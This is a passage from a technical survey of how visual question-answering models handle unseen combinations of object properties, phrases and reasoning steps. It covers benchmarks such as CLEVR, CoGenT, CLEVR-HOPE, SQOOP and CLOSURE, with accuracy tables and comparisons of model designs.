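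Johnson and colleagues then removed all such questions and scored the models on the rest. The attention model's accuracy on questions about properties fell significantly. On counting questions, no model did better than the question-only network, and on existence questions, none did better than always giving the most common answer. They conclude that the models had not learned what the spatial words mean and were relying on absolute position. The counting and existence results are especially strong evidence because the models gained nothing from the image on those questions.

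### Comparing and combining

In the 2016 experiments, every model scored about 50%, no better than guessing, on questions that ask whether two objects share a property. Yet the attention model was good at naming the properties of one object. Johnson and colleagues suggested that it could not attend to two objects at once. In the 2017 rerun, they replaced the attention model's final linear layer with a small network, and its accuracy on comparing colours rose from 55.5% to 71.2%. This casts some doubt on their explanation, because at least part of the problem seems to have been in how the model turned the information it had gathered into an answer.

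The structure of a question also affected accuracy. In a chain question, each step depends on the one before, as in "What colour is the cube left of the sphere that is behind the cylinder?" A tree question has separate branches, as in "What colour is the cube that is left of the sphere and behind the cylinder?" Both examples contain two spatial relations, but the attention model scored 92% on chain questions of this kind and only 74% on tree questions. To answer a tree question, a model has to find two sets of objects and then identify the objects that belong to both.

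People scored 92.6% overall on CLEVR, based on the majority answer from three crowd workers for each of 5,500 test questions. A system can exceed this score and reach 100% because CLEVR's answer key is exact. People did worst on questions that involve counting, where slips are easy to make.

### How models reached 99.8%

Within a year, models scored higher than people. Johnson and colleagues trained one network to translate questions into programs, then assembled a neural module network to run each program on the image. The system scored 96.9% when they trained it with the correct programs for all 700,000 training questions.

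*FiLM* (Perez, Strub and colleagues, 2017) reached 97.7% without using any programs. An ordinary convolutional network turns the image into feature maps, each of which records how strongly some visual feature is present at each position. A second network takes the question as input and produces two numbers for each map F, a multiplier γ and an offset β. The model then replaces F with γF + β, so the question can strengthen some features and switch off others.

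Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, reached 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR with a system called NS-VQA. One part turns the image into a list of objects, another turns the question into a program, and ordinary Python code runs the program on the list. Yi and colleagues first trained the question parser on 270 questions with their correct programs, three from each question family. They then trained it on the other questions, rewarding it whenever its program produced the right answer. NS-VQA needs few example programs partly because its designers had already written code for all of CLEVR's operations. Later systems had almost no room to improve, and *NeSyCoCo* (2024) reports 99.7%.

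The 2017 module network answered 88.6% of questions correctly with only 9,000 correct programs to learn from, but Yi and colleagues found that it recovered only about half of the programs. It often produced a long, wrong program that happened to lead to the right answer.

Perez and colleagues trained a version of FiLM that combined information from different image positions only at the end, by keeping the highest value of each feature across the image. It still scored 95.3% on CLEVR, so a model can beat the human score on that benchmark without moving step by step from object to object. The full FiLM model sometimes gave inconsistent answers. For one image, it correctly counted one grey object and two cyan ones, but also answered that there were equal numbers of each.

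### Moving the objects

Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, tested whether such models still answer correctly when objects move in ways that should not affect the answer. They trained a second network, the adversary, to change the model's answer by rearranging the objects in a scene. The adversary could not add, remove or recolour anything. After each rearrangement, a program checked that the scene still followed CLEVR's rules for placing objects, and ran the question's functional program to confirm that the correct answer had not changed. This is a black-box test because the adversary learns only from the model's answers.

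The adversary earned the largest reward for changing a model's correct answer to a wrong one. Mouselinos and colleagues trained it separately on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, 30 times for each size. They also tried up to 5,000 random rearrangements per question. The table gives average accuracy in percent. TbD is a later module network, and MDETR is a transformer that also learns to detect objects.

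| Model | Original CLEVR | Random rearrangement | Adversary, sets of 1,000 | Adversary, sets of 100 | Adversary, sets of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 96.2 | 95.8 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 83.9 |
| 2017 module network | 96.9 | 96.7 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 84.3 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 94.0 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 96.1 | 93.7 |
| Transformer given the scene graph | 96.8 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 94.7 | 89.3 |

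The adversary lowered accuracy most when it could specialise in ten questions. With 1,000 questions, it lowered accuracy by only one to three points. Random rearrangement had almost no effect on accuracy, so the standard CLEVR score seems to be a fair guide to how these models perform on ordinary scenes of this kind. It is a poor guide to the worst case. The failure of the random search is a little surprising, because FiLM gets nearly 4% of ordinary questions wrong and the search made thousands of attempts. Perhaps most of them broke the placement rules.

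Perception cannot explain all the errors. The transformer in the last row of the table receives the exact scene graph instead of an image, so it cannot mistake a cube for a cylinder, but its accuracy still fell by more than seven points on sets of ten. MDETR also identified all the objects correctly in the altered scenes that Mouselinos and colleagues inspected. They could not tell whether FiLM's errors came from perception or reasoning.

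Questions about counting and existence were the easiest to exploit. Mouselinos and colleagues think this is because these questions often take more steps. The question-only network had also beaten chance on these types of question, so reliance on the wording might be another reason, but the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

A small survey suggests that the altered scenes were not unusually hard for people. Participants saw 20 pairs of scenes, each with a question, and judged whether the answer was the same for both. They were right 91% of the time when the answer had not changed, even though a model had failed on all of those pairs. The survey did not ask for the answers themselves, so it only shows that people could tell whether the answer had changed.

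Adding altered scenes to one model's training data made it only marginally more robust, and slightly less accurate on the original questions. The altered scenes contained only the usual kinds of object, and the questions stayed the same. Models with near-perfect scores on CLEVR also make many more mistakes when cubes and cylinders swap colours. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) found in *CLOSURE* that these models often fail when familiar phrases occur in new combinations.

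## Testing unseen combinations of object properties

The standard CLEVR test contains no new kinds of object, so it cannot show whether a model recognises a familiar shape in a colour it has not seen on that shape. Researchers can test this only by keeping some combinations of shape and colour out of the training set.

### Cubes and cylinders swap colours

Johnson and colleagues made such a test alongside CLEVR. CLEVR-CoGenT, short for "compositional generalisation test", uses the same generator with two different colour rules:

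| Shape | Colours in condition A | Colours in condition B |
|---|---|---|
| cube | grey, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
| cylinder | red, green, purple, cyan | grey, blue, brown, yellow |
| sphere | all eight | all eight |

Models are trained on condition A and tested on both conditions. Three shapes and eight colours make 24 pairs. Condition A contains 16 of them, with four colours for cubes, four for cylinders and all eight for spheres. The other eight pairs, such as red cubes and grey cylinders, appear only in condition B.

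The swap punishes a model that infers colour from shape. Suppose a model can recognise a cube but ignores its colour. In condition A it can guess one of the four cube colours and be right 25% of the time. In condition B the same guesses are always wrong, while a random choice among all eight colours would be right 12.5% of the time. A model that does use the colour in the image can fail in the same way if it also relies on the shape. By Bayes' rule,

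P(colour | appearance, shape) ∝ P(appearance | colour, shape) × P(colour | shape)

In the training data, P(red | cube) = 0, so a model that has learned this probability will never call a cube red, even if it looks red. This causes no errors in condition A, which has no red cubes.

Color also predicts shape. If the three shapes are equally common, two thirds of the red objects in condition A are cylinders and the rest are spheres. A model that calls every red object a cylinder is therefore right two thirds of the time in condition A and never in condition B. Many CLEVR questions identify an object by its shape, so this mistake can also cause wrong answers to questions about other properties.

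The attention model named the colours of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in condition A and 51% of the time in condition B. Its accuracy on the colours of spheres hardly changed, so the new images were not harder in general. 51% is far above chance, so the model did use the colour in the image, but it often relied instead on the colours it had learned to associate with each shape.

On questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, the attention model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models' accuracy did not fall. A red metal cube is new to the models, but Johnson and colleagues point out that the training images include metal cubes and red metal objects.

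Later models did better but were still less accurate in condition B. The module network TbD, from *Transparency by Design* (2018), had an overall accuracy of 98.8% in condition A and 75.4% in condition B, so its error rate rose about twentyfold. When asked to find the cubes in one image from condition B, it found the grey and blue ones but not all of them. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports a smaller fall, from 97.4% to 83.5%. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey, concludes that closer supervision of the reasoning steps and extra training examples reduce such failures but do not eliminate them.

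Many papers also report scores after fine-tuning, a short period of extra training, on condition B. TbD then scored 96.9% in condition A and 96.3% in condition B, whereas the best earlier model scored 76.1% and 92.7%. Perez and colleagues also found that their FiLM model forgot much of what it had learned from condition A. These results show how well a model can learn new pairs without losing old ones, but they are no longer evidence of compositional generalisation, because the model has now been trained on the pairs that were previously held out, such as red cubes.

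Small differences between published scores may mean little. *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant* (2018) points out that Perez and colleagues tested FiLM on the part of a validation set they had not used for fine-tuning, while the paper on TbD is unclear about which sets its examples came from.

### What CoGenT leaves untested

Venkataraman, Rao and colleagues, in *Can you even tell left from right?*, argue that CoGenT's objects are too few and too simple, and that the same pairs of objects occur together in training and test scenes. By their count, the average test scene contains 20.89 pairs that also occurred together in training, each about 318,000 times.

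That count appears to ignore colour. If scenes with three to ten objects are equally common, the average scene has 20.5 pairs, so nearly every pair must have counted as familiar, even though condition A has no red cubes. The overlap is therefore not a serious problem for questions about the colour of a cube, but it is for questions about spatial relations, because a model has seen a cube left of a sphere many thousands of times in training.

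Venkataraman and colleagues built a dataset, UOUC, that avoids this overlap. It has 380 classes of figures from the game Dungeons and Dragons, divided into ten groups. Each training scene draws all its figures from one group, and each test scene mixes figures from different groups, so no two figures appear together in both training and test scenes. On yes/no questions about spatial relations, nine models scored between 49.3% and 52.6%, compared with 50.7% for a baseline given only the question.

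The models clearly failed this test, but the new pairs may not have been the reason. The main results do not compare new pairs with familiar ones, so the models may never have learned spatial relations in these scenes. They may also have had trouble recognizing the figures. One of the image networks that supplied features to the models found only 44% of the figures in a scene, although Venkataraman and colleagues note that an object detector did better on these figures than on ordinary photographs.

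Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, raise a different objection, which is that CoGenT removes certain pairs from the training images but not from the training questions. A question can still mention a red cube, and in condition A the answer to "Is there a red cube?" is always "no". A model could learn to answer "no" whenever it reads "red cube", and its failure in condition B would then be partly linguistic.

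### Holding out one pair at a time

To remove this leak, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues created CLEVR-HOPE, which consists of 29 experiments. Each holds out one pair of property values, such as "rubber" and "cylinder", by removing every image that shows the pair and every question that mentions it. The 29 pairs cover all six ways of combining two of CLEVR's four properties.

Each experiment has four test sets. Two contain ordinary CLEVR scenes and questions, one with the held-out pair and one without it. The other two contain single-object scenes, with questions only about whether the object matches a description, such as "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" These simple questions test whether a model can recognise the new combination without having to follow relations or ignore other objects. A model that always answers "no" to the simple questions about the held-out pair scores 75%.

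Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mainly tested LXMERT, a 2019 transformer that processes images and text. They trained it on 25,000, 200,000 or 560,000 questions and measured the gap between its accuracy on familiar and held-out pairs. With enough data, over 93% of the combinations of model and held-out pair beat the 75% baseline on the simple questions, so the models usually generalised to some extent. But the average gap on ordinary CLEVR questions levelled off at 5 to 6 points as the training data increased.

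The size of the gap depended on how many pairs of the same type the model could learn from. CLEVR has two materials and three shapes, which make only six pairs, and for these the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. When there were 16 or 24 possible pairs, as with material and colour or colour and shape, the gap was usually close to zero. The training sets were all the same size, so a model with more pairs to learn from saw fewer examples of each.

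An alternative explanation is that colour may be easy to combine with other properties, since the experiments with 16 or 24 pairs all involve colour. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues checked this by using only pairs of colour and shape, and varying how many appeared in training from 4 to 24. The gap was again larger when there were fewer pairs.

This may help to explain why CoGenT is so hard, since it removes eight of the 24 colour-shape pairs. CLEVR-HOPE removes only one, and each colour and each shape still appears in many other pairs. However, the two tests used different models, and LXMERT relies on an object detector that had already learned about shapes and colours from other images.

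### Isolating the causes of failure

A new dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. It may have more cluttered scenes, wordier questions and objects in different colours. *Super-CLEVR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) varies these factors separately. Its scenes are built like CLEVR's but show 21 models of cars, motorbikes, aeroplanes, buses and bicycles. Their parts can have their own colours, so a blue car can have a red wheel.

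| Factor | What Li and colleagues change |
|---|---|
| Visual complexity | Parts get their own colours and materials, then surfaces get patterns. The layouts and questions stay the same. |
| Question redundancy | Questions include more or fewer unnecessary details, such as "large" when there is only one bus. |
| Concept distribution | Some shapes, colours and materials become rarer than others. |
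| Concept compositionality | Each shape has its own mix of colours, instead of every colour being equally likely. |

To vary concept distribution, Li and colleagues make the i-th value on a list occur in proportion to a⁻ⁱ. With a = 1, all values are equally common. With a = 2, each value is twice as common as the next, so the most common of the eight colours appears 128 times as often as the rarest.

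The last factor is closest to CoGenT and has two versions. In one, similar vehicles have different colour mixes, so a truck's mix differs from a sedan's although both are cars. In the other, all cars share one mix and all aeroplanes share another. Comparing the two shows whether a model confuses the colours of vehicles that look alike.

Every model Li and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the training and test data differed, but the models were sensitive to different changes. Systems that work through a program step by step were more robust to changes in redundancy, whereas FiLM and the transformer MDETR were more robust to changes in visual complexity. NS-VQA, which turns the image into a list of objects before reasoning about it, was more robust to changes in how common each property value is. A single test that mixed these changes could have made either kind of system look better.

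Li and colleagues also improved NS-VQA by keeping track of its uncertainty. Suppose a question mentions a red car, and the detector rates the only car in the image as 55% likely to be brown and 45% likely to be red. NS-VQA labels it brown and finds no red car. The improved version, P-NSVQA, multiplies the probabilities of all the steps and chooses the most likely route through the program, so it can still use the car. P-NSVQA did better than the other models on three of the four factors.

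### Fewer kinds of object in training

In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl and colleagues (2026) vary how many kinds of object a model sees while keeping the number of images the same. Each kind is a unique combination of properties. Their version of CLEVRTex has eight shapes, three sizes and eight materials, which make 192 kinds. They hold out 20% of these for testing and build three training sets from the rest, containing 80%, 40% and 20% of all kinds. Each training set has 40,000 images, with three to six objects and an average of 42 questions per image.

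Kapl and colleagues do the same for MOVi-C, which has 108 kinds of object. Super-CLEVR has 2,688. When they held out 20% of these, the models did about as well on unseen objects as on familiar ones, so they made the test harder by reducing the training sets to 10%, 5% and 1% of the possible kinds.

A transformer with two or five layers receives the question and an encoding of the image, and chooses an answer. Kapl and colleagues compare two ordinary image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP2, with object-centric versions of each. DINOv2 describes an image with 256 vectors, one for each small patch. Its object-centric version, DINOSAURv2, learns to rebuild those vectors from seven, enough for six objects and a background. The table shows the five-layer transformer's accuracy in percent on unseen kinds of object, with a row for each training set and a column for each kind of input.

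| Training set | Question only | DINOv2 | DINOSAURv2 (object-centric) | SigLIP2 | SigLIPSAUR2 (object-centric) | True object properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, most varied | 42.0 | 85.4 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 99.2 |
| CLEVRTex, middle | 41.8 | 70.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 97.5 |
| CLEVRTex, least varied | 41.4 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 58.4 | 59.3 | 76.2 |
| Super-CLEVR, most varied | 45.0 | 68.1 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 93.3 |
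| Super-CLEVR, middle | 44.9 | 63.0 | 60.8 | 66.8 | 62.4 | 91.6 |
| Super-CLEVR, least varied | 43.9 | 51.7 | 52.1 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 67.0 |
| MOVi-C, most varied | 48.7 | 60.0 | 59.2 | 62.0 | 61.6 | 96.3 |
| MOVi-C, middle | 47.8 | 56.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 | 57.9 | 84.2 |
| MOVi-C, least varied | 48.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 55.3 | 78.8 |

With DINOv2, accuracy on CLEVRTex fell from 85.4% to 55.4% as the training set became less varied. The question-only baseline scored about 41%, so with the least varied training set, seeing the image improved accuracy by only 14 points. The equivalent gain on MOVi-C was six points.

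An in-distribution test would have hidden this decline, and choosing a training set by that test would have meant picking the one that generalised worst. With the smaller answer network, DINOv2's accuracy on unseen kinds of CLEVRTex object fell from 69.5% to 50.0% as the training set became less varied, while its accuracy on familiar kinds rose from 73.9% to 82.6% because there were fewer kinds to learn.

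The last column of the table shows results for an oracle, a model that receives the true properties of every object instead of an image. After training on the least varied CLEVRTex set, it answered 99.6% of questions correctly when the objects had familiar combinations of properties, but only 76.2% when the combinations were new. The errors came from the answer network, which had learned rules that did not carry over to new combinations, so better vision could not have prevented them.

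The benefit of object-centric encoders depended mostly on the size of the answer network. With two layers, they did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons across worlds, training sets and encoders. With five layers, they did worse in all six comparisons on the most varied training sets, by up to 3.8 points, while the differences on the least varied sets were less than one point in either direction. Kapl and colleagues conclude that object-centric encodings are better for harder generalisation, but that advantage almost disappears with the larger network.

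Lower computation is a stronger argument for object-centric representations. The answer network needs about four times as much computation per step with DINOv2's encoding as with DINOSAURv2's. On the most varied Super-CLEVR set, DINOv2 needed 1.5 times as much total computation as DINOSAURv2 to match its best score, and three times as much to beat it by 3.5 points.

Having fewer vectors is not enough to produce these results. When Kapl and colleagues reduced DINOv2's output to seven vectors with a simple clustering method, accuracy on the most varied CLEVRTex set fell by 32.6 points. But the object-centric encoders had extra training on the synthetic scenes, which might explain some of their advantage.

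### How much a test object shares with the training objects

Tests that use unseen combinations can differ greatly in difficulty. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* by training more than 5,000 models on six datasets. The models had to name all the relevant properties in an image rather than answer questions, and a response counted as correct only if every property was right.

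Camposampiero and colleagues number the difficulty levels by how many properties a test object is sure to share with its closest match in training. Suppose the properties are size, shape and colour, and the test object is a small blue cube:

| Level | What the training set lacks |
|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing, so this is an ordinary in-distribution test |
| 2 | Small blue cubes, although small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects all occur |
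| 1 | Whole pairs, such as small cubes of any colour |
| 0 | Individual values, such as anything blue |

At level 2, a network can succeed even if it has learned "small cube" as a single unit, because it only has to add a colour. At level 1, the network needs to separate size from shape.

Almost every model scored perfectly on the ordinary test, and none succeeded at level 0. Between level 0 and the ordinary test, accuracy usually rose with the level. On two of the datasets, dSprites and Shapes3D, most models scored close to 100% when all the pairs were familiar, but struggled when pairs were missing. Earlier studies had used different levels, so their conclusions about whether networks generalise are hard to compare.

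CoGenT shows the same pattern. Accuracy on the new cubes and cylinders fell by 34 points for colour, which they combine with shape in unfamiliar ways, but by nine points for material, which appears only in familiar pairs. This pattern may also explain part of Kapl and colleagues' results. Their least varied CLEVRTex set has about 38 kinds of object, so it lacks at least 26 of the 64 possible pairs of shape and material. Reducing variety also makes the test objects less similar to anything in training. Camposampiero and colleagues kept the amount and variety of the training data fixed, so their study shows that similarity matters independently of both.

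Training for up to 240 times as many steps did not improve accuracy on unseen combinations, but changing the network did. On Camposampiero and colleagues' version of CLEVR, a standard network, ResNet-18, named all the properties correctly for 24.7% of unseen combinations. Using a separate network for each property raised this to 54.0% but made the model several times larger. Separating only the first layer and the final classifiers raised it to 54.3% and added at most 16% to the model's size.

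### More data or more varied data

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether the simplest remedy, training on more data, helps models that fail on new combinations. They used images of single objects, chose two properties with n possible values each, and let each value appear in k combinations during training. With three digits, three colours and k = 2, a network is trained on six of the nine coloured digits and has to recognise the other three.

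In that experiment the network recognised nearly all the digits in familiar combinations, but its accuracy fell by about 78% on the new ones. Like a model that infers colour from shape in CoGenT, it did worse than guessing, which would be right one time in three. In each dataset, accuracy fell much less for at least one property, by between 3% and 17%. Uselis and colleagues had tested the networks under favourable conditions, even using the test set to choose the best version of each.

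Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the number of training images and still found drops of 60–80% on unseen combinations. This is limited evidence that more data does not help, because they used k = 1, meaning that each colour occurred with only one digit. The label could therefore depend on either the colour or the digit, and more images of the same kind could not resolve this ambiguity. CLEVR-HOPE is a fairer test because each value in the held-out pair also appears in other pairs.

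Adding new combinations worked much better. Networks that had seen less than about 10% of the possible combinations performed at chance on the rest. Those that had seen 25–75% reached 60–80% accuracy, and those that had seen more exceeded 90% on most datasets.

The networks that generalised well had also organised their internal vectors in a particular way. The vector for a combination was close to the sum of one vector for each property:

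u(blue, circle) ≈ u(blue) + u(circle)

If this holds exactly, a classifier can work out a combination it has never seen from three that it has:

u(blue, circle) = u(blue, square) + u(red, circle) − u(red, square)

Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the property vectors are also sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that gets all the others right. With ten colours and ten shapes, training on 20 combinations would be enough to classify the other 80 correctly. In practice, networks needed training on far more than two combinations per value to develop this structure.

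Large pretrained encoders already generalize to unseen combinations to some extent. In tests by Uselis and colleagues, CLIP was best on colour and DINOv2 on shape, and for every dataset at least one encoder identified some property with over 90% accuracy. All the pretrained encoders beat a network trained from scratch, but they still did better when the small classifier on top was trained on more combinations. Camposampiero and colleagues instead found that pretrained networks generally did worse than those trained from scratch. They tested older networks and continued training them on the new task, whereas Uselis and colleagues left the encoders unchanged, which might explain the difference.

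Kapl and colleagues compared quantity and variety most directly, by training on between 1,024 and 40,000 images from each set. Nearly all their models did at least as well with 16,384 images from the most varied set as with all 40,000 from the middle one. But on MOVi-C, variety made little difference with about 8,000 images or fewer, because the models barely beat the question-only baseline.

In *COGITAO*, Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme failure with combinations of actions. Their models receive a grid of coloured shapes and a list of transformations, such as "move up, then rotate", and must produce the resulting grid. The best model got 79.0% of grids exactly right on familiar two-step lists but 0.1% on new lists made from the same transformations. It often applied a transformation it had been trained on instead of the one requested. Neither more training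 examples nor longer training helped.

The best models generalized to some new scenes, solving 90.1% of grids with three or four objects after training on grids with one or two. COGITAO supports the case against relying on the quantity of training data, but its main experiments do not show how much a wider range of training lists would help.

In CLEVR-HOPE, Uselis and colleagues' experiments and Kapl and colleagues' study, new combinations therefore helped more than further examples of the old ones, at least for fairly small networks and synthetic images. Collecting more photographs would also add some variety, but not in a controlled way. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible adjective-noun combinations, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple", were rare or missing in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images.

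## Testing unseen combinations of phrases and reasoning steps

CoGenT and its successors change the objects in the images. Other tests keep the same kinds of image and combine familiar phrases or reasoning steps in new ways. A model that understands "the cube that is the same size as the ball" in a question about colour should also understand it in a question that involves counting. Much of this research concerns neural module networks, because their design seems to ensure that they can recombine what they have learned.

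### How a neural module network works

A neural module network builds a different network for each question from small, reusable networks called modules. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) used a standard grammar parser to choose and connect the modules. For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module highlights the red shapes and another highlights the circles. A third shifts the circle highlight to the area above the circles. A fourth keeps only the places where the two highlights overlap, and a fifth checks whether anything is left.

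Training adjusts all the modules together to make the final answers correct, without specifying what each module should do. Researchers hope that a module used in every question about red things will learn to find red things.

Later versions learn to choose the layout, meaning which modules to use and how to connect them. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Reason*, predicted it directly from the question, without a parser, and made nearly 50% fewer errors on CLEVR than the best attention models. The 2017 module network of Johnson and colleagues has one module for each operation in a CLEVR program. In general, one step of a module network is

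hᵢ = M(pᵢ)(hₓ, h_left, h_right)

Here pᵢ is the i-th operation in the program, such as `filter_color`, and M(pᵢ) is the module for that operation. The module takes the image features hₓ and the outputs of up to two earlier steps. An operation like `OR` takes two earlier outputs, a filter takes one, and `scene` takes none. A classifier turns the output of the last step into an answer.

If each module has learned only its own operation, the network can run any valid program, including programs that were not in the training data. SQOOP and CLOSURE test whether trained modules are actually this independent.

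### SQOOP: familiar objects with new partners

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, created SQOOP, a dataset of yes/no questions of the form "Is there an X R of Y?", such as "Is there an A left of a B?" Each image shows five letters or digits in random positions. The 36 characters and four relations (left of, right of, above and below) give 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 possible questions.

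For each character X, the training set includes only k randomly chosen partners Y. The paper calls k "#rhs/lhs", the number of right-hand-side objects for each left-hand-side object. When k = 1, a model trains on 144 questions and must answer the other 4,896. In a control version with k = 35, every question occurs in training. All the training sets have about a million examples, so those with fewer questions have more images per question.

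The hardest version contains a spurious correlation between the two characters. If A appears only with B during training, a model can predict B from A without reading the rest of the question. It can then learn a single rule for the pair, which will be useless when A appears with C.

SQOOP also prevents some shortcuts. When the answer to "Is there an A left of a B?" is "no", the image still contains an A and a B, along with some other character to the left of the B and another to the right of the A. A model therefore cannot answer correctly just by checking that both characters are present, or that something is left of the B.

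Without such distractors, a new phrase may not test composition. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues) examined gSCAN, a related benchmark in which a model follows instructions such as "walk to the red square cautiously". Reordering the words in these instructions doesn't change which object is meant. One gSCAN test uses the new phrase "yellow square", but a model needs both words to find the target in only 62.7% of the examples. *ReaSCAN* added distractors that a model could mistake for the target if it ignored a word or swapped two descriptions. On the most complex instructions, one model's accuracy was 89.8% with random distractors and 52.8% with the new ones, although a stronger model was hardly affected.

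### Trees, chains and learned layouts

FiLM and MAC both had error rates below 1% on SQOOP after training on every question. When each character appeared with only one partner in training, FiLM got 34.7% of the new questions wrong and MAC got 13.7% wrong. Guessing would get 50% wrong. MAC works through a question in several steps, focusing on different words and image regions at each. In the three of 15 runs where it generalised almost perfectly, it had learned to focus on X in one step and Y in another.

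Bahdanau and colleagues compared these models with neural module networks that each used three modules, one for X, one for Y and one for the relation. They connected the modules in two main ways:

- In a tree, the modules for X and Y each look at the image, and the relation module combines their outputs.
- In a chain, the module for X looks at the image and passes its output to the module for Y, which passes its own output to the relation module.

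With one partner per character, the tree was almost perfect and the chain did barely better than chance. The chain learned the task easily when it trained on every question, but it still generalised poorly with 18 partners, so modularity alone was not enough for good generalisation.

In a tree, the module for B does the same job whichever character comes first, but in a chain it takes the previous module's output as input, and in training it receives only the outputs for B's partners. When k = 1, a rough calculation suggests that about 13 of the 36 characters never come second in a training question, so their modules do not get even this limited training.

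The researchers had chosen the tree because they knew the task. Next, they let the network learn the probability of using the tree instead of the chain, starting from different values. The table shows the results with one partner per character. In "Residual" networks, the question words determine all of a module's weights, whereas in "Find" networks, the modules share most of their weights.

| Initial probability of the tree | Final probability, Residual | Error rate, Residual | Final probability, Find | Error rate, Find |
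|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 31.9% | 0% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 56% | 1.6% | 94% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 96% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.4% |

Networks that started with a 10% chance of using the tree layout never switched to it. This is expected if both layouts can fit the training questions, since training would then do little to push the network toward the tree. Bahdanau and colleagues consider even 10% a lucky start, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with question length.

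The Residual network that started at 50% answered well without settling on either the tree or the chain layout. On its own, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. The mixture usually gave the right answer, but with less confidence than a pure tree.

In another experiment, they fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to use. The error rate was 27.2% with one partner per character and 2.8% with two. Nine of the ten runs with two partners were almost perfect, whereas MAC succeeded in only one of its ten runs with two partners. A second partner breaks the perfect correlation between X and Y, and this small change was usually enough for a network that already had the right layout to succeed.

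### CLOSURE: familiar phrases in new places

In CLOSURE, Bahdanau and colleagues tested models that had been trained on CLEVR and already scored close to 100% on its standard test. CLEVR questions can identify an object by its position, as in "left of the cube", or by a shared property, as in "the same size as the cube". Spatial phrases like the first occur in many kinds of question, but matching phrases like the second never occur in comparisons or alongside "and" or "or". CLOSURE puts matching phrases into places where CLEVR uses only spatial ones.

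The four-object scene used earlier to explain CLEVR's programs can illustrate one such substitution. It contains a large red metal cube (A), a large blue rubber cube (B), a small green metal cylinder (C) and a large red rubber cylinder (D). A question in CLEVR's style is "How many things are cylinders or metal things that are left of the blue cube?" CLOSURE replaces "left of" with "the same size as":

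| Step | With "left of" | With "the same size as" |
|---|---|---|
| find the cylinders | C, D | C, D |
| find the blue cube | B | B |
| apply the relation to the blue cube | C | A, D |
| keep the metal things | C | A |
| combine with the cylinders (`OR`) | C, D | A, C, D |
| count | 2 | 3 |

Only one operation has changed, from `relate` to `same_size`. A CLEVR-trained model has seen both operations thousands of times, but never `same_size` in the same program as `OR`.

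Each of the seven tests has 3,600 test questions and makes a different substitution:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | Is there a ball that is the same colour as the cube left of the cylinder? |
| embed_mat_spa | Is there a ball behind the cube that is the same colour as the cylinder? |
| compare_mat | There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the cylinder? |
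| compare_mat_spa | There is another cube that is the same size as the ball; is it the same colour as the thing left of the cylinder? |
| and_mat_spa | What colour is the thing that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cube? |
| or_mat | How many things are balls or cubes that are the same size as the cylinder? |
| or_mat_spa | How many things are balls left of the cube or cylinders that are the same colour as the cube? |

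The next table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of models that were not trained on CLOSURE. NS-VQA is the symbolic system that runs a predicted program on a list of objects. The last two columns are for module networks that were given the correct program for each question. The older modules come from the 2017 module network, and the vector modules are a new design by Bahdanau and colleagues.

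| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Older modules, correct programs | Vector modules, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| embed_mat_spa | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| compare_mat | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| or_mat | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
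| or_mat_spa | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

The researchers also scored these models on the most similar CLEVR questions, which use familiar combinations. FiLM scored 91.0% on the counterpart of or_mat, and NS-VQA scored 100% on the counterpart of and_mat_spa. The new combinations therefore caused most of the drop in scores.

Some of the scores look even worse when compared with guessing. The answers to the counting questions are 1, 2 or 3, in equal proportions, so a model that always answers "2" would score about 33% on or_mat, barely below FiLM's 34.4%. On the comparison tests, guessing would score about 50%, so a score of 66% is closer to chance than to perfect.

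The averages also cover training runs that differed widely. The standard deviation on or_mat was 28 points for NS-VQA and 13 for MAC. The original implementation of MAC scored 57.8% on or_mat, compared with 75.2% for the version in the table, but it did better on and_mat_spa. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but this variation can't explain a fall from 100% to 33.3%.

### Why correct programs did not rescue the older modules

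Given the correct programs, the older modules scored 44.8% on or_mat, compared with 94.4% on similar CLEVR questions. Those programs specified the right modules in the right order, so the lower score must have come from the modules themselves.

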